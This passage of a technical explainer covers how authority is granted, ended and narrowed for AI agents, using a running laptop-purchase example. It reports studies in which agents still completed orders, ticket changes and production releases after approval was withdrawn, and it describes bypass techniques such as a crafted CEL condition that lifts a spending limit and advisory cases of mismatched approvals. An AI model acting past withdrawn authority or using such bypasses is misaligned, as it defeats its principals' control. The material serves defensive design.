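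The model also includes obligations, such as accepting a licence, and conditions, such as the time of day or whether the system is under attack. Park and Sandhu cite a 1997 proposal by Thomas and Sandhu in which a system creates rights only when a task needs them, and using those rights consumes them.

Two things have to change before this model fits an agent. Its ongoing checks apply to a single use, such as playing a film, whereas Dana's agent places a series of orders that each last a second or two. The check has to cover the whole task. The attributes also need a trustworthy and timely source, which Park and Sandhu left to whoever builds the system. A mandate service would be that source. For Dana's purchase its record might look like this:

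| Part of the record | Entry | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Laptops for 16 new employees | Dana's approval |
| Condition | The budget for the purchase is open | Finance system |
| Condition | Dana has no conflict of interest with the vendor | Conflict register |
| Ending event | Vendors have confirmed 16 laptops | Purchasing system |
| Ending event | Dana or an administrator withdraws approval | Mandate service |
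| Latest end | 17:00 | Clock |

At 11:00 the purchasing system reports the sixteenth confirmation. The mandate service compares the report with the ending events and marks the mandate as finished. When the agent tries to place another order, the vendor or a proxy in front of it checks with the service and refuses the order. The unwanted authority now lasts only as long as the report takes to arrive, instead of six hours. A frozen budget could suspend the agent until Dana decides what to do, while a conflict of interest could block one vendor. The agent can read the record but can't change it.

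Asking the service before every action would be slow for an agent that makes thousands of price lookups. A company could require the agent to check with the service before each order, but let price lookups continue until the service sends notice that the mandate has ended. If that notice gets lost, the agent can keep looking up prices until its token expires, but it still can't buy anything.

McGuinness's draft specifies part of such a service, because it includes a check that the approved task is still active before each new token is issued. But in the core draft a task can only be active, revoked or expired, so once all the laptops have arrived, a person or program must still revoke it. An optional extension adds a way to mark a task as complete. The draft also does not check whether an action serves the stated purpose, so any order that fits the approved list passes.

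A rival protocol, AAuth, takes a similar approach. *AAuth-Mission*, an April 2026 draft, covers creating a mission, issuing tokens for it and managing its lifecycle. *AAuth Now Has a Mission Layer* supports the addition but argues that the lifecycle is incomplete and that the authority a mission confers is unclear.

### Whether existing standards could do the same job

McGuinness argues that a company already using OAuth needs another record because each existing object is insufficient. A structured authorization request can express detailed limits but has no lifecycle of its own. Short-lived access tokens expire quickly, but a refresh token lets the agent obtain more. A consent record only proves that someone once agreed. Bucci and colleagues add that standards for revocation signals provide a way to send them but do not establish who decides that a task is over.

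Dana's purchase supports this up to a point. Her structured request lists three vendors and a spending limit. The agent's 15-minute tokens keep renewing from 11:00 until 17:00. The company has a channel for revocation signals but sends none, because no one has left, lost a password or broken a rule. The request, the tokens and the channel all work, but the agent still keeps its authority for six hours.

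A small program could revoke the agent's refresh token at the authorization server when the purchasing system records the sixteenth laptop. No vendor would then receive a new token for the agent, and the last old one would stop working within 15.5 minutes. The delay can be shorter if the company also sends revocation signals and the vendors act on them. McGuinness describes an existing specification, FAPI Grant Management, that lets a server keep consent as a record which others can query and revoke.

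Together, these parts can end a grant when the work is finished, if some component can detect that it is finished and has permission to revoke the grant. The new record doesn't remove that requirement, because a mandate in McGuinness's draft also stays active until it expires unless the end of the task is reported.

A shared record is more useful when one task involves many grants. If each vendor relied on a different authorization server, the company would have to identify the three grants that belonged to the purchase and revoke each one. Every token in McGuinness's design carries the identifier of the approved task, so the company could trace the tokens to one decision. However, the core draft works within a single organisation's systems and leaves cross-company status and revocation notices to optional extensions. For Dana's purchase, with one server and a clear end point, the small program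 is probably enough.

### Objections to a mandate service

Many purposes have no end that a machine can recognise. A purchasing system can count 16 laptops, but no database records when someone has learned enough about a market. One answer is to end the mandate when a person takes a specified action, such as approving the final report. If that person forgets, the mandate continues until its expiry time, so the principal still has to choose a sensible expiry time.

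Even a measurable event may not show that a mandate's purpose has been met. PORTICO treats passing tests as a sign that the agent no longer needs a file, and it completed fewer tasks partly because it closed access too early. Similarly, if Dana's mandate ends when the order is confirmed and a vendor cancels at 13:00, the agent can't replace the missing laptop until Dana approves a new mandate. Ending the mandate at delivery would avoid this problem but keep it active for days.

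The service would also attract attackers, because anyone who controlled it could restore authority to agents that had finished their work, or stop every agent in the company at once. Signatures make it harder to forge a mandate outside the service, and the company can restrict who may change a record. In McGuinness's design the authorization server keeps the record, so the company has no extra server to defend, and an attacker who took over that server could issue tokens anyway. But the systems that report events would also become targets. An attacker could stop the agent early by sending a false report from the purchasing system, or keep it running by suppressing a true one.

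Usage control has been hard to put into practice, for reasons that also apply here. *Specifying a Usage Control System* finds that continuous checks make it much harder to specify what a system should do, especially when several events happen at once. An approval withdrawn while an order is in progress is one such case. The authorization library Casbin offers usage control through an extension rather than in its core, according to its *Usage Control (UCON)* documentation. Among agent systems, Surapani and colleagues found few documented deployments in which people could reliably trace an action to a human principal, keep it within what that person delegated and contest it afterwards.

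If the service is down, vendors must choose whether to refuse or continue, as they would after any failed status lookup. Bucci and colleagues would refuse by default when a service can't confirm that authority is current. They accept exceptions for emergency access and safety-critical systems, where refusal may do more harm than continuing. For example, cutting off an agent that manages a hospital's oxygen supply could kill someone, whereas refusing a laptop order for ten minutes is a nuisance. Bucci and colleagues still want designers to justify each exception in advance.

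Letting vendors reuse a recent answer for longer would reduce the interruptions. In a ten-minute outage, vendors that may reuse an answer for one minute will refuse orders for nine to ten minutes. If they may reuse it for 15 minutes, a vendor that checked just before the outage can continue without interruption, but a finished mandate could stay usable for almost 15 minutes even when the service is working.

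## When approval is withdrawn while an action is pending

Suppose each of Dana's vendors checks her mandate with the authorization server before every order and never reuses an old result. At 13:59:58 one vendor's service checks the mandate, finds it active, and starts processing an order for four laptops. It sets aside the stock, calculates the tax and contacts the payment company. At 14:00:00 Dana withdraws her approval. At 14:00:03 the service writes the order to its database, and Dana's company owes $5,600. The service checked the mandate when it should have and got a correct result, but the agent still had authority for three seconds after Dana withdrew her approval.

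The write at 14:00:03 is the commit point, the last moment when the service could have withheld the order. Programmers call this kind of failure a time-of-check to time-of-use race. In the classic case, a program checks that a file is safe to open, and an attacker swaps the file before the program opens it.

Agents leave longer gaps between checking something and acting on it than most programs do, because the language model may spend seconds choosing the next step. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) examined 66 simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks. In 56 of them, an early step read something that a later step assumed was unchanged. Merging such pairs of steps into single tools in the chat tasks cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness across ten browser agents. For example, an advertisement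 that loads late can cover the button an agent has chosen and receive the click. The paper's remedy checks the page for changes just before each action, but a gap of about a tenth of a second remains because browsers offer no way to freeze a page during the check.

A shorter gap mostly makes it less likely that a withdrawal falls inside it. If Dana withdraws approval at a random moment in an hour when the agent places one order, the chance of landing in a five-second gap is 1 in 720, and the chance of landing in a tenth-of-a-second gap is 1 in 36,000. Those odds don't hold if someone can choose the moment, or if the agent places thousands of orders.

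### Why the check on the order still passes

At the commit point, many services check the record they are about to change, not whether the change is still approved. On the web, a client can send its change with the version tag of the record it last read, and the server applies the change only if the tag still matches. Fielding and Reschke (2014) write in *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP/1.1)* that the purpose is to prevent "lost updates", in which one client overwrites another's work.

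Dana's withdrawal changes a record on her company's authorization server. The order, price and stock are on the vendor's server and are the same at 14:00:03 as they were at 13:59:58, so the tag matches and the vendor's service writes the order.

Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested this in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, using a ticket service and a separate approval service. After an agent prepared an update to a ticket, the test changed only the approval, leaving the ticket's version and the request the same.

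| Protection | Approval withdrawn before the last check | Approval withdrawn after the last check |
|---|---|---|
| None | Change applied | Change applied |
| Version tag on the ticket | Change applied | Change applied |
| Client checks both services again before sending | Change refused | Change applied |
| Separate final check just before the write | Change refused | Change applied |
| Single-use reservation from the approval service | Change refused | Change refused |

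Each cell covers 15 runs, three with each of five models, and the outcome never varied within a cell. The models only copied out a prepared change before the approval was altered, so the table shows how the services behaved, not how well the models judged. All five set-ups also applied the change when the approval was still valid.

### Five requirements at the commit point

Under Santos-Grueiro's rule, which he calls commit-time authorization, a service may produce an effect only if at least one justification for that effect is complete and current at the commit point. A justification has up to five parts.

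| Part | What it must establish | For Dana's order |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | A live approval covers this exact effect | Dana has not withdrawn approval for these four laptops |
| Premises | The facts behind the approval are still current | The vendor's price list is the version Dana's approval relied on |
| Dependencies | Earlier steps have finished | Finance has completed its budget check |
| Binding | The request matches the approved effect | Vendor, model, quantity and amount are the same |
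| Eligibility | The request came by a permitted path | Nobody has cancelled sub-agent A, which sent the order |

Every policy must require the grant and the binding, but it can leave out the other three where they don't apply. Dana approved up to 20 laptops, not this particular order. A standing approval like this can still satisfy the rule if the authorization server derives a statement from it for each exact order.

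Let *x* be the state of the world and the request at the commit point, and *C* the set of justifications that come with the request. The rule is then

CTA(*x*, *C*) ≡ ∃*J* ∈ *C* : Valid(*x*, *J*),

where Valid means that every required part of *J* holds and that all the parts belong to *J*. One stale justification does no harm if another is complete. If the finance director had separately approved the same four laptops, the vendor could accept the order after Dana's withdrawal.

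PORTICO, Santos-Grueiro's system for closing access after a subtask, also rechecks a handle just before an action takes effect. Commit-time authorization extends this check to facts that other organisations hold.

### Two invalid approvals that look like one valid one

Requiring all the parts to belong to the same justification prevents a subtle error. Suppose a manager gives approval 3 for changing ticket 42 while the ticket is at version 7. Someone then edits the ticket, making it version 8. The manager gives approval 4 for changing version 8, then withdraws it. Nobody withdraws approval 3.

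| Evidence | Is the approval live? | Is its ticket version current? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | No, version 7 |
| Approval 4 | No | Yes, version 8 |
| Live status from 3, ticket version from 4 | Yes | Yes |

A service that checks each requirement separately finds a live approval, approval 3, and then a statement, issued for approval 4, that the ticket is at the right version. Both are genuine and current, so the service applies the change, even though no live approval covers it at version 8. The edit might have added a warning from the customer that led the manager to withdraw approval 4.

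To prevent this, each issuer signs its statement with its justification's identifier, and the service refuses to combine statements from different justifications. In a constructed test, Santos-Grueiro's software refused the combined evidence, while a copy without the identifier check allowed the change. He also proved that every accepted justification contains a live approval given at the record's current version. The proof assumes that the policy requires a version, that issuers are honest and that no two justifications share an identifier. If an issuer reuses an identifier, the service can again accept combined evidence.

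If one organisation knows both the approval and the ticket version, it can write the version into the approval. The identifiers are for cases where the two come from different owners. Santos-Grueiro found this error only in cases he constructed, so there is no evidence yet of how often it happens in practice.

### Advisories from released products

Mismatched and outdated approvals occur in released software. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories from the agent products OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code. He set the selection rules before reading the advisories. Each advisory had to name a fixed version, an approval or similar permission, and a lasting effect outside that permission's scope.

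In 12 of the 17, the product carried out something the approval had never covered, though nothing changed between approval and action. GitLab's *GHSA-hwpq-rrpf-pgcq* (2026) describes one in which OpenClaw trimmed spaces from a command before displaying it for approval but ran the untrimmed version. A program name with a trailing space could therefore start a different program from the one the approver saw.

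In the other five cases, a relevant fact changed after approval. According to GitLab's *GHSA-8g75-q649-6pv6* (2026), a caller could get approval to run a script, rewrite the script, and then run the new contents under the old approval, because the text of the command stayed the same. The case closest to Dana's is a queued OpenClaw action that still ran after someone had tightened the policy.

The vendors treated all 17 cases as faults and fixed them, so they are ordinary bugs, unlike the check of Dana's mandate, which the vendor did correctly but early. These cases can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because 13 concern OpenClaw and the selection rules excluded anything that wasn't fixed. Checking only for withdrawal would miss most of these failures, because in 12 of them the approval was still in force but covered something else.

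Some agent software is designed to run an approved call without rechecking the approval or the outside facts behind it. Santos-Grueiro found this in LangChain, a widely used library for building agents, and in the toolkit for OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. OpenAI's agent toolkit meets part of the rule, because it looks up the decision when the tool runs and ties it to the call's arguments.

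### Joining the check to the write

A service that holds both the approval and the record can lock them while it checks the justification and writes the change. If a withdrawal gets the lock first, the service refuses the change; otherwise the change stands and the principal has to undo it. CommitGate, Santos-Grueiro's implementation, checks early to catch requests that are already invalid, and the service checks again inside the lock.

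Designers have to decide how late a withdrawal can still stop an action. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) offers two cut-offs. The earlier one is when the gateway admits the call, and the later one is when a final guard checks again, immediately before the action takes effect. If the vendor admitted Dana's order at 13:59:58, her withdrawal would miss the earlier cut-off but meet the later one.

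A vendor can't lock a record on Dana's own server. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation, which carries the approval from one service to the other for a short time:

1. The approval service checks the justification and issues a reservation. It names the exact effect, the version of the record, an expiry time and a number that works only once.
2. The vendor's service verifies the reservation.
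3. In a single transaction, the vendor's service marks the number as used and writes the order. It refuses any later attempt with the same number.

If the effect lies outside that transaction, a crash can use up the approval without the effect occurring, as with Assay's single-use mandates. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) accepts this outcome for its own approvals.

Like a lease, the reservation outlives a withdrawal until it expires. If it lasts for a time τ and each service's clock is within ε of the true time, the last possible use comes

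τ + 2ε

after issue. Santos-Grueiro tested this with a simulated clock. A reservation issued at tick 10 with expiry at tick 12 survived a withdrawal at tick 11, and the service refused it from tick 13.

A ten-second reservation issued at 13:59:58 would therefore let Dana's vendor write the order at 14:00:03 without breaking the rule. A one-second reservation would stop this order, but also every legitimate order that takes the vendor five seconds to process. The vendor would do better to finish the slow work first and ask for the reservation at 14:00:02. By then Dana has withdrawn, so the approval service refuses. A withdrawal in the second between the reservation and writing the order could still come too late.

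Removing that last second requires either a reservation that the principal can revoke or a commit that both services coordinate. Either way, the vendor depends on the company's server when it makes the write. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) takes the first approach, using single-use permits that the final service checks for revocation. When Santos-Grueiro ran its code, it refused a permit whose approval had been withdrawn but accepted a permit issued for version 7 of a ticket for an action on version 8, so the revocation check did not protect against changes to the ticket.

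*AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) records each request in its own database before sending it to an outside provider, such as the payment company Stripe. Withdrawing approval before the request is recorded blocks it. After that, the system can't recall the request and has to rely on the provider's own cancellation. In 30 trials on Stripe's test system, Tong, Dai and Guo sent a confirmation and a cancellation of the same payment at overlapping times. The cancellation took effect every time, though 30 trials don't guarantee that it always will.

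### What the proofs cover

Santos-Grueiro wrote his proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. He proves that every effect in the log had a complete, valid justification when it happened, even if approvals, versions and permitted paths change between writes. This holds if every write passes through the service, and each check and the write that follows it form one indivisible step. He also proves that each reservation works at most once and only for the effect it names.

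He also proved that a service can break the rule if, after a withdrawal, it acts on a check made before it, and that a program can break the rule by writing without going through the service. The theorems are about a model of the system, and don't establish that the Python programs match that model or that a service recovers correctly from a crash.

### The cost in time and refused work

On a desktop and on cloud machines, the full path through CommitGate, including the reservation, took a median of 47 to 57 milliseconds. CommitGate added less than one millisecond on average over a simpler program that made the same checks and used the same reservations, so that figure excludes the time the checks and reservations take. Putting the two services on separate machines in one data-centre zone added two to three milliseconds.

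Other designs are slower. The AID-Guard prototype raised the median request time from 2.9 to 6.8 seconds, mostly because of repeated checks and database writes that Tong and colleagues had not optimised.

Refusals can force workers to start again as well as delay them. When 16 workers tried to change the same record at once, one succeeded and 15 had to start again, because the first write changed the version that all their reservations were tied to. A longer reservation didn't help. When the workers changed different records, all succeeded with ten-second reservations. With 100-millisecond reservations, 95.5% succeeded on one cloud machine, but almost none did on a desktop where all 16 shared a single client program and waited a median of 342 milliseconds for their turn.

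### Relying on the model to notice

Instead of building this machinery, a company might tell the agent to stop if it loses approval. Santos-Grueiro tested this with five models on 18 tasks that involved lasting changes to local services. The instructions allowed a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions. The agent received either no signal, a factual notice, or a tool for checking the current status. The services in these runs didn't check authority themselves.

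| Model | Unauthorised completions, no signal | With a notice | With a status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because its provider refused some requests as possible cyber-security misuse.

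The first column partly reflects the design of the cases. Without a signal, no tool could reveal the change in 22 of the 36 cases, so any agent that finished the task broke the rule. In the other 14, the agent could have discovered the change by rereading the record. Sonnet still completed 9 of these without authority, GPT 8 and Gemma 13.

Notices worked well for the three stronger models. The status tool helped only if the model called it. GPT called it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, but Sonnet did so in only 12. In 12 of its 15 failures with a notice, Qwen sent the write together with the preparation step, before any notice could arrive.

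A cautious model can also abort harmless actions. In a separate test, each model saw an explicit warning that a required fact was no longer valid and had to choose between committing and aborting. GPT went ahead in 4 of 215 such cases, but it also aborted all 54 harmless ones. Qwen went ahead in 207 of 215 and completed every harmless case. The models could not check again in this test, and one of the two answers was labelled "safe_commit", which may have influenced them.

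A model that always obeyed withdrawal notices would still fail if the withdrawal came after its last turn. In Santos-Grueiro's LangChain runs, the software showed the model the current state, waited for a person's approval, and then ran the call without going back to the model. He changed the relevant facts after the model had seen the state but before the call ran, and all 28 writes went through without valid authority. In matching runs with checks before the tool and in the ticket service, all 28 writes failed.

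In one LangChain case, an approval became invalid without any outside change. All five models bundled two edits to a ticket that a person had approved at version 7. The first edit moved the ticket to version 8, which invalidated the approval for the second. LangChain applied both edits, while the protected version refused the second. Whether that refusal is useful depends on the ticket. The same policy also led to refusals when a field that the agent had never read changed.

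In the longer OpenHands runs, agents fixed historical bugs in a Python library, tested the fixes and tried to publish them. After an agent had read its approval for production, the release owner withdrew it without telling the agent. When the service checked only the code repository's version, all 12 attempts by GPT, Fable and Sonnet reached production. With the grant check in place, none of 12 did. The code passed its tests in every case, so the test results did not reveal the problem. In the runs with the grant check, no agent asked for the approval's status before first trying to publish.

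After the refusal, the agents published to a separately approved staging area in 11 of the 12 runs and stopped in the other. The release instructions named staging as the fallback, so this result doesn't show that agents find permitted alternatives unaided. Qwen and Gemma rarely reached the publishing step, so their runs provide little evidence either way.

Standard measures of success can miss actions taken after approval is withdrawn. In three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a public benchmark, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the customer's approval just before the first change to the account. Gemma, GPT, Fable and Sonnet still made the change in all 12 runs and received full marks, because the scorer checks only the final database.

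Telling a model that approval has been withdrawn prevents wasted attempts and can help the agent find a permitted route, but the service still has to check at the commit point that approval holds. Cancelling the agent's run doesn't replace that check, because an action already sent can take effect after the cancellation, as *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) demonstrates.

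### Effects and facts outside the check

Commit-time authorization protects only effects that pass through the service making the check. If the agent can also order laptops by email, and a salesperson enters the order by hand, the check on the vendor's website can't stop that order. Zheng and Yang therefore want the boundary to cover every route to the same effect, whether through email, a browser or another agent, but the company has to find those routes itself.

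The policy must also name every fact that matters. If Dana's policy leaves out conflicts of interest, the vendor's service can make a perfect check at 14:00:03 and still accept an order from her brother's company. Shu (2026), in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, tested a similar check on simulated actions whose authority changed after approval. An early check let through all 4,403 actions that had become invalid, while a full check at the commit point stopped all of them and allowed all 5,899 valid ones. But Shu's system let through 25% of a wider set of 2,560 attacks written by Zheng and Yang, because its policy didn't cover facts such as where some of the data had come from. CONTINUITY let none through, although Zheng and Yang developed both it and the tests.

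Adding every available fact to the policy causes the opposite problem, blocking harmless actions. Santos-Grueiro ran nine harmless cases in which something unrelated to the effect had changed. All nine went through when the policy named only the facts that bore on the effect, but none did when it used one counter for the whole service.

An agent discloses information before its order is final. To get a delivery quote, Dana's agent might send a vendor the names and home addresses of 16 new employees at 13:59. The vendor can refuse the order at 14:00:03, but it already has the addresses. The commit point for that information was when the agent sent the request, so the company would have needed a check before the message left its own systems.

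## How authority is narrowed for a sub-agent

Dana's agent may order from three vendors until 17:00. Suppose it asks sub-agent A to order eight laptops from vendor 1 before noon. A doesn't need permission to order from the other two vendors or to order after noon, so the main agent should give A less authority than its own. Vendor 1 has never dealt with A, so it needs a way to confirm that the main agent was allowed to give A this authority.

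*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) compares three ways to narrow the authority of a sub-agent, A. The main agent can place A's orders itself, so that A never holds a credential; ask the company's server to issue a narrower token for A; or make a narrower credential from the one it already holds. The third option avoids a call to the server, but it requires a way to stop A from removing the new limits.

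### Macaroons

A macaroon is a credential that any holder can restrict further without contacting the service that issued it. Birgisson and colleagues built macaroons from HMAC, a standard function that computes a short code from a secret key and a message. Nobody can compute the code without the key, or recover the key from the code.

The service starts with a secret root key *K* and a public identifier *id*. Each restriction, or caveat, *c* then adds one link to a chain in which the previous code serves as the key for the next:

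*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, *id*)

*s*ᵢ = HMAC(*s*ᵢ₋₁, *c*ᵢ)

The macaroon contains the identifier, the caveats in readable text, and only the last code. Birgisson and colleagues give the example of a storage service that keeps data in numbered chunks (the codes are abbreviated):

| Macaroon | Caveats | Code it contains |
|---|---|---|
| First | None | 90..fc = HMAC(*K*, *id*) |
| Second | Chunks 100 to 500 | f5..30 = HMAC(90..fc, "chunk ∈ {100..500}") |
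| Third | Chunks 100 to 500; read only | 0a..9f = HMAC(f5..30, "operation == read") |

Anyone who holds the second macaroon can make the third, because the key for the next step, f5..30, is part of the second. Someone who holds only the third can add a fourth restriction but can't recover the second macaroon, because the third doesn't contain f5..30. Deleting the words "operation == read" doesn't work either, because the service recomputes the chain from *K* and gets f5..30, which doesn't match the attached code, 0a..9f.

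The service then tests every caveat against the request, and all of them must hold. If A's macaroon contains "before 12:00" and A adds "before 17:00", the noon limit still applies. The service therefore doesn't need to work out which of two caveats is stricter.

The main agent keeps its own, broader macaroon after making a narrower one for sub-agent A. If A obtains a copy of the broader macaroon, the narrowing doesn't limit it, because anyone who presents a macaroon can use it unless a caveat ties it to a particular key or network address.

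Macaroons take little computation to make. On a server processor of the time, computing an HMAC took 2.8 microseconds, compared with 458 for an RSA signature, the common public-key alternative. But verifying a macaroon requires the secret key *K*, and anyone who has *K* can make a macaroon with no caveats, so only the issuing service can verify it. Dana's company would have to share a secret key with each vendor, or each vendor would have to issue its own macaroons.

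Biscuit, a later format, uses public-key signatures, so any service with the issuer's public key can verify a token that its holder has narrowed. It expresses restrictions in a variant of Datalog, a logic programming language, so the verifying service has to run a Datalog engine. *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026), one of several drafts on this problem submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, adds signed chains to the token formats that OAuth services already use, so those services don't need the extra engine.

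### A chain of signed tokens

*Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) takes the same approach and specifies every check. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the IETF and that expires after six months. Niyikiza, whose company Tenuo develops the reference software, posted a first version in March 2026 and replaced it in June with one that expires on 17 December. The IETF's register listed the June version as an individual submission, outside the streams that lead to a published standard.

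In this design, the company's server signs a root token for the main agent. The token contains the agent's public key, an expiry time, a list of tools and the limits on each tool's arguments. To delegate to sub-agent A, the main agent writes a child token with A's public key and a shorter list of tools, and signs it with its own private key. A then sends the vendor the whole chain, from the root token to its own token.

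In an example from Niyikiza's March version, the root token covers reading any file in the folder /data and searching an index, for one hour. Its holder may pass these rights on but not use them. Two minutes later, the holder derives a token for another agent. The new token allows that agent to read only /data/q3-report.pdf, for 30 minutes, and does not allow searching. The verifier tests six rules, which the draft calls invariants.

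| Invariant | What the verifier tests | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Who may sign | The key named in the parent signed the child | The holder of the folder token signed the one-file token |
| Depth | The child's depth is the parent's plus one and within the maximum, which no child can raise | Depth goes from 0 to 1, and the maximum stays at 3 |
| Lifetime | The child expires no later than the parent and was not issued before it | The child expires 28 minutes before the parent |
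| Capability | The child's tools are a subset of the parent's, and each limit is at least as tight | One file replaces the folder, and searching is gone |
| Link to the parent | The child contains a hash, or digital fingerprint, of this exact parent | The one-file token works only under this folder token |
| Key possession | The caller has signed this call with the key named in the last token | The second agent signs its request to read the report |

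The maximum depth limits how many times agents can pass the authority on. Each handover requires the vendor to trust one more agent's choices. A manipulated agent could narrow a token in an attacker's favour without breaking any rule, for instance by restricting it to a single vendor that the attacker controls.

The child needs a hash linking it to its parent because one agent may hold two root tokens with the same key, and the key's signature on the child doesn't show which one it came from. Suppose Dana's agent also has a root token for replacing broken laptops at the same three vendors. Without the hash, A could present a token derived for the first purchase under the root token for the second. The order would pass the other five tests but count as part of the wrong task. If someone had revoked the first root token, A could get around the revocation by using the second.

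To meet the last invariant, A signs a short statement with each call, giving the tool, the exact arguments, the time and the identifier of A's token. The recommended tolerance for the time is 30 seconds either way, so a stolen statement could work for about a minute. This does little harm if the call only reads a file. For purchases and other actions with lasting effects, the service must also remember the statements it has accepted and refuse repeats.

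In June, Neil objected on the OAuth working group's mailing list that narrowing removes nothing, since the parent tokens stay valid. He asked what prevents an agent at the end of the chain from sending the root token back to an agent further up. The last invariant prevents this reuse at the vendor. A sees the root token in its chain, but would need the main agent's private key to place an order with it or derive a new token from it. But the draft doesn't define how agents present tokens to each other, so an agent that accepted a token from another agent without asking for proof that the sender held the key would still be exposed.

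The protection also disappears if the main agent and A can use the same private key, for example because both run on one machine and can read the same file. The March version required a new key whenever authority passed from planning to carrying out calls, but the June version only recommends one.

### Deciding which limit is tighter

The vendor compares A's order with the limits in A's own token, the last in the chain. It has already checked that these limits are at least as tight as the main agent's, so it doesn't test the order against the main agent's limits as well. A mistake in that earlier check could therefore give A authority that the main agent never had.

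A child's limit is at least as tight as its parent's if every value that satisfies the child's also satisfies the parent's:

for all *v*: child accepts *v* ⇒ parent accepts *v*.

Nobody can try every possible value, so the draft gives a rule for each kind of limit. The results for some limits on laptop orders would be:

| Parent's limit | Child's limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At most $30,000 per order | At most $12,000 per order | Accepted |
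| Vendor 1, 2 or 3 | Vendor 1 | Accepted |
| Any model except X | Any model except X and Y | Accepted |
| Any model except X and Y | Any model except X | Refused, because it would allow Y |
| Vendor 1, 2 or 3 | Any vendor except 2 | Refused, because it would allow a fourth vendor |
| 1 to 20 laptops | Exactly 8 laptops | Accepted |
| 1 to 20 laptops | 4 or 8 laptops | Refused, although it is tighter |

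The last refusal occurs because the verifier must reject any combination the draft doesn't list, and the draft has no entry for a list of values under a numerical range. The main agent can get around this by giving A two tokens, one for exactly four laptops and one for exactly eight.

If a token limits any argument of a tool, it must list every argument that the tool may receive, and a child token must list the same ones. Suppose the company's server limits the vendor and the quantity but doesn't list the model. An order that specifies a model is then invalid under the root token, so the main agent can't later restrict A to one model. To allow that restriction, the server must list the model with "any value" as its limit when it issues the root token.

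### Why the rules compare text

The March version also allowed limits written as file patterns, regular expressions (a notation for text patterns) and general conditions. It required verifiers to compare these limits as text, without interpreting them.

Niyikiza requires any comparison method to finish in finite time, to give the same answer in every implementation, and never to accept a wider limit. These requirements are hard to meet when comparing meanings, because deciding whether one condition implies another can be very slow, or impossible in general. Regular expressions also differ between programming languages, so one vendor's software might accept a token that another's refuses. The method may refuse limits that really are tighter. The agent must then return to the company's server for a new root token, which takes time, but accepting a wider limit would grant extra authority.

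The March rules refused many child tokens whose limits were narrower than the parent's. If the parent's limit was a regular expression, the child had to repeat it exactly or name a single value that matched it. If the parent's limit was "not (X or Y)", the verifier refused "not (X, Y or Z)", even though it allows less. The same restriction written as a list of excluded values would have passed, because the draft let a child add to such a list. An agent could therefore be unable to narrow a token just because whoever wrote the root token had chosen the wrong notation.

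Text rules can also allow too much. The March version defined the star in a pattern as any run of characters up to the next slash, so /data/* covers /data/q3-report.pdf but not /data/reports/q3.pdf, which is in a subfolder. Yet the comparison rule accepted /data/reports/* as a narrower version of /data/*, because its text begins with the same characters and is longer. The child could then read /data/reports/q3.pdf even though its parent could not, which the rule was supposed to prevent.

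### A condition that raises a limit a hundredfold

For general conditions, the March version used the Common Expression Language (CEL), in which "&&" means "and" and "||" means "or". Suppose the parent's condition is `amount < 10000`, and the verifier accepts any child that begins with the parent's condition in brackets followed by "&&". That seems safe, since "and" can only add requirements. But the child could contain:

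`(amount < 10000) && true || amount < 1000000`

CEL evaluates "and" before "or", just as arithmetic does multiplication before addition. It therefore reads the condition as:

`((amount < 10000) && true) || (amount < 1000000)`

The child's text begins with the original $10,000 limit but adds a $1,000,000 limit as an alternative, and an order only has to meet one of them. The service therefore accepts an order for $500,000, which raises the effective limit from $10,000 to $1,000,000 even though the original condition is still in the text.

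The March version prevents this by fixing the form of the text. The child must repeat the parent's condition in brackets, followed by "&&" and the new condition in its own brackets. It may add more conditions in the same way, but nothing else. The attacker's text would then have to read:

`(amount < 10000) && (true || amount < 1000000)`

The condition in the second pair of brackets is always true, so the limit stays at $10,000. When comparing tokens, the verifier only has to count brackets and never evaluates the condition. It has to skip brackets inside quoted text, or an attacker could use them to make the count wrong and hide an "or" between two conditions.

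The verifier rejects `amount < 5000` as a child of `amount < 10000`, even though it is stricter, because the child's text doesn't repeat the parent's. The agent has to write `(amount < 10000) && (amount < 5000)`. Conditions accumulate this way along a chain of several agents, and most of them no longer have any effect.

In June, Niyikiza removed patterns, regular expressions, CEL and negation from the core of the draft. They can return only as extensions, each with its own published comparison method, and a service that doesn't recognise an extension must refuse the request. The folder example also changed. Its root token now names two files, and the child gets one of them. That makes the comparison simple, but to grant access to a folder whose files don't exist yet, Dana's company would now need an extension that every service involved supports.

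Even a simple-looking extension is easy to get wrong. Both versions sketch an extension for folders that first resolves steps such as "..", so that /data/../payroll doesn't count as part of /data. The March sketch then tested whether the path began with the folder's name, so /database would also have counted as part of /data. The June sketch requires the path to lie beneath the folder. Niyikiza's formal checks of the comparison rules are still in progress. An automated search found no counterexample among cases with up to eight limits and eight values.

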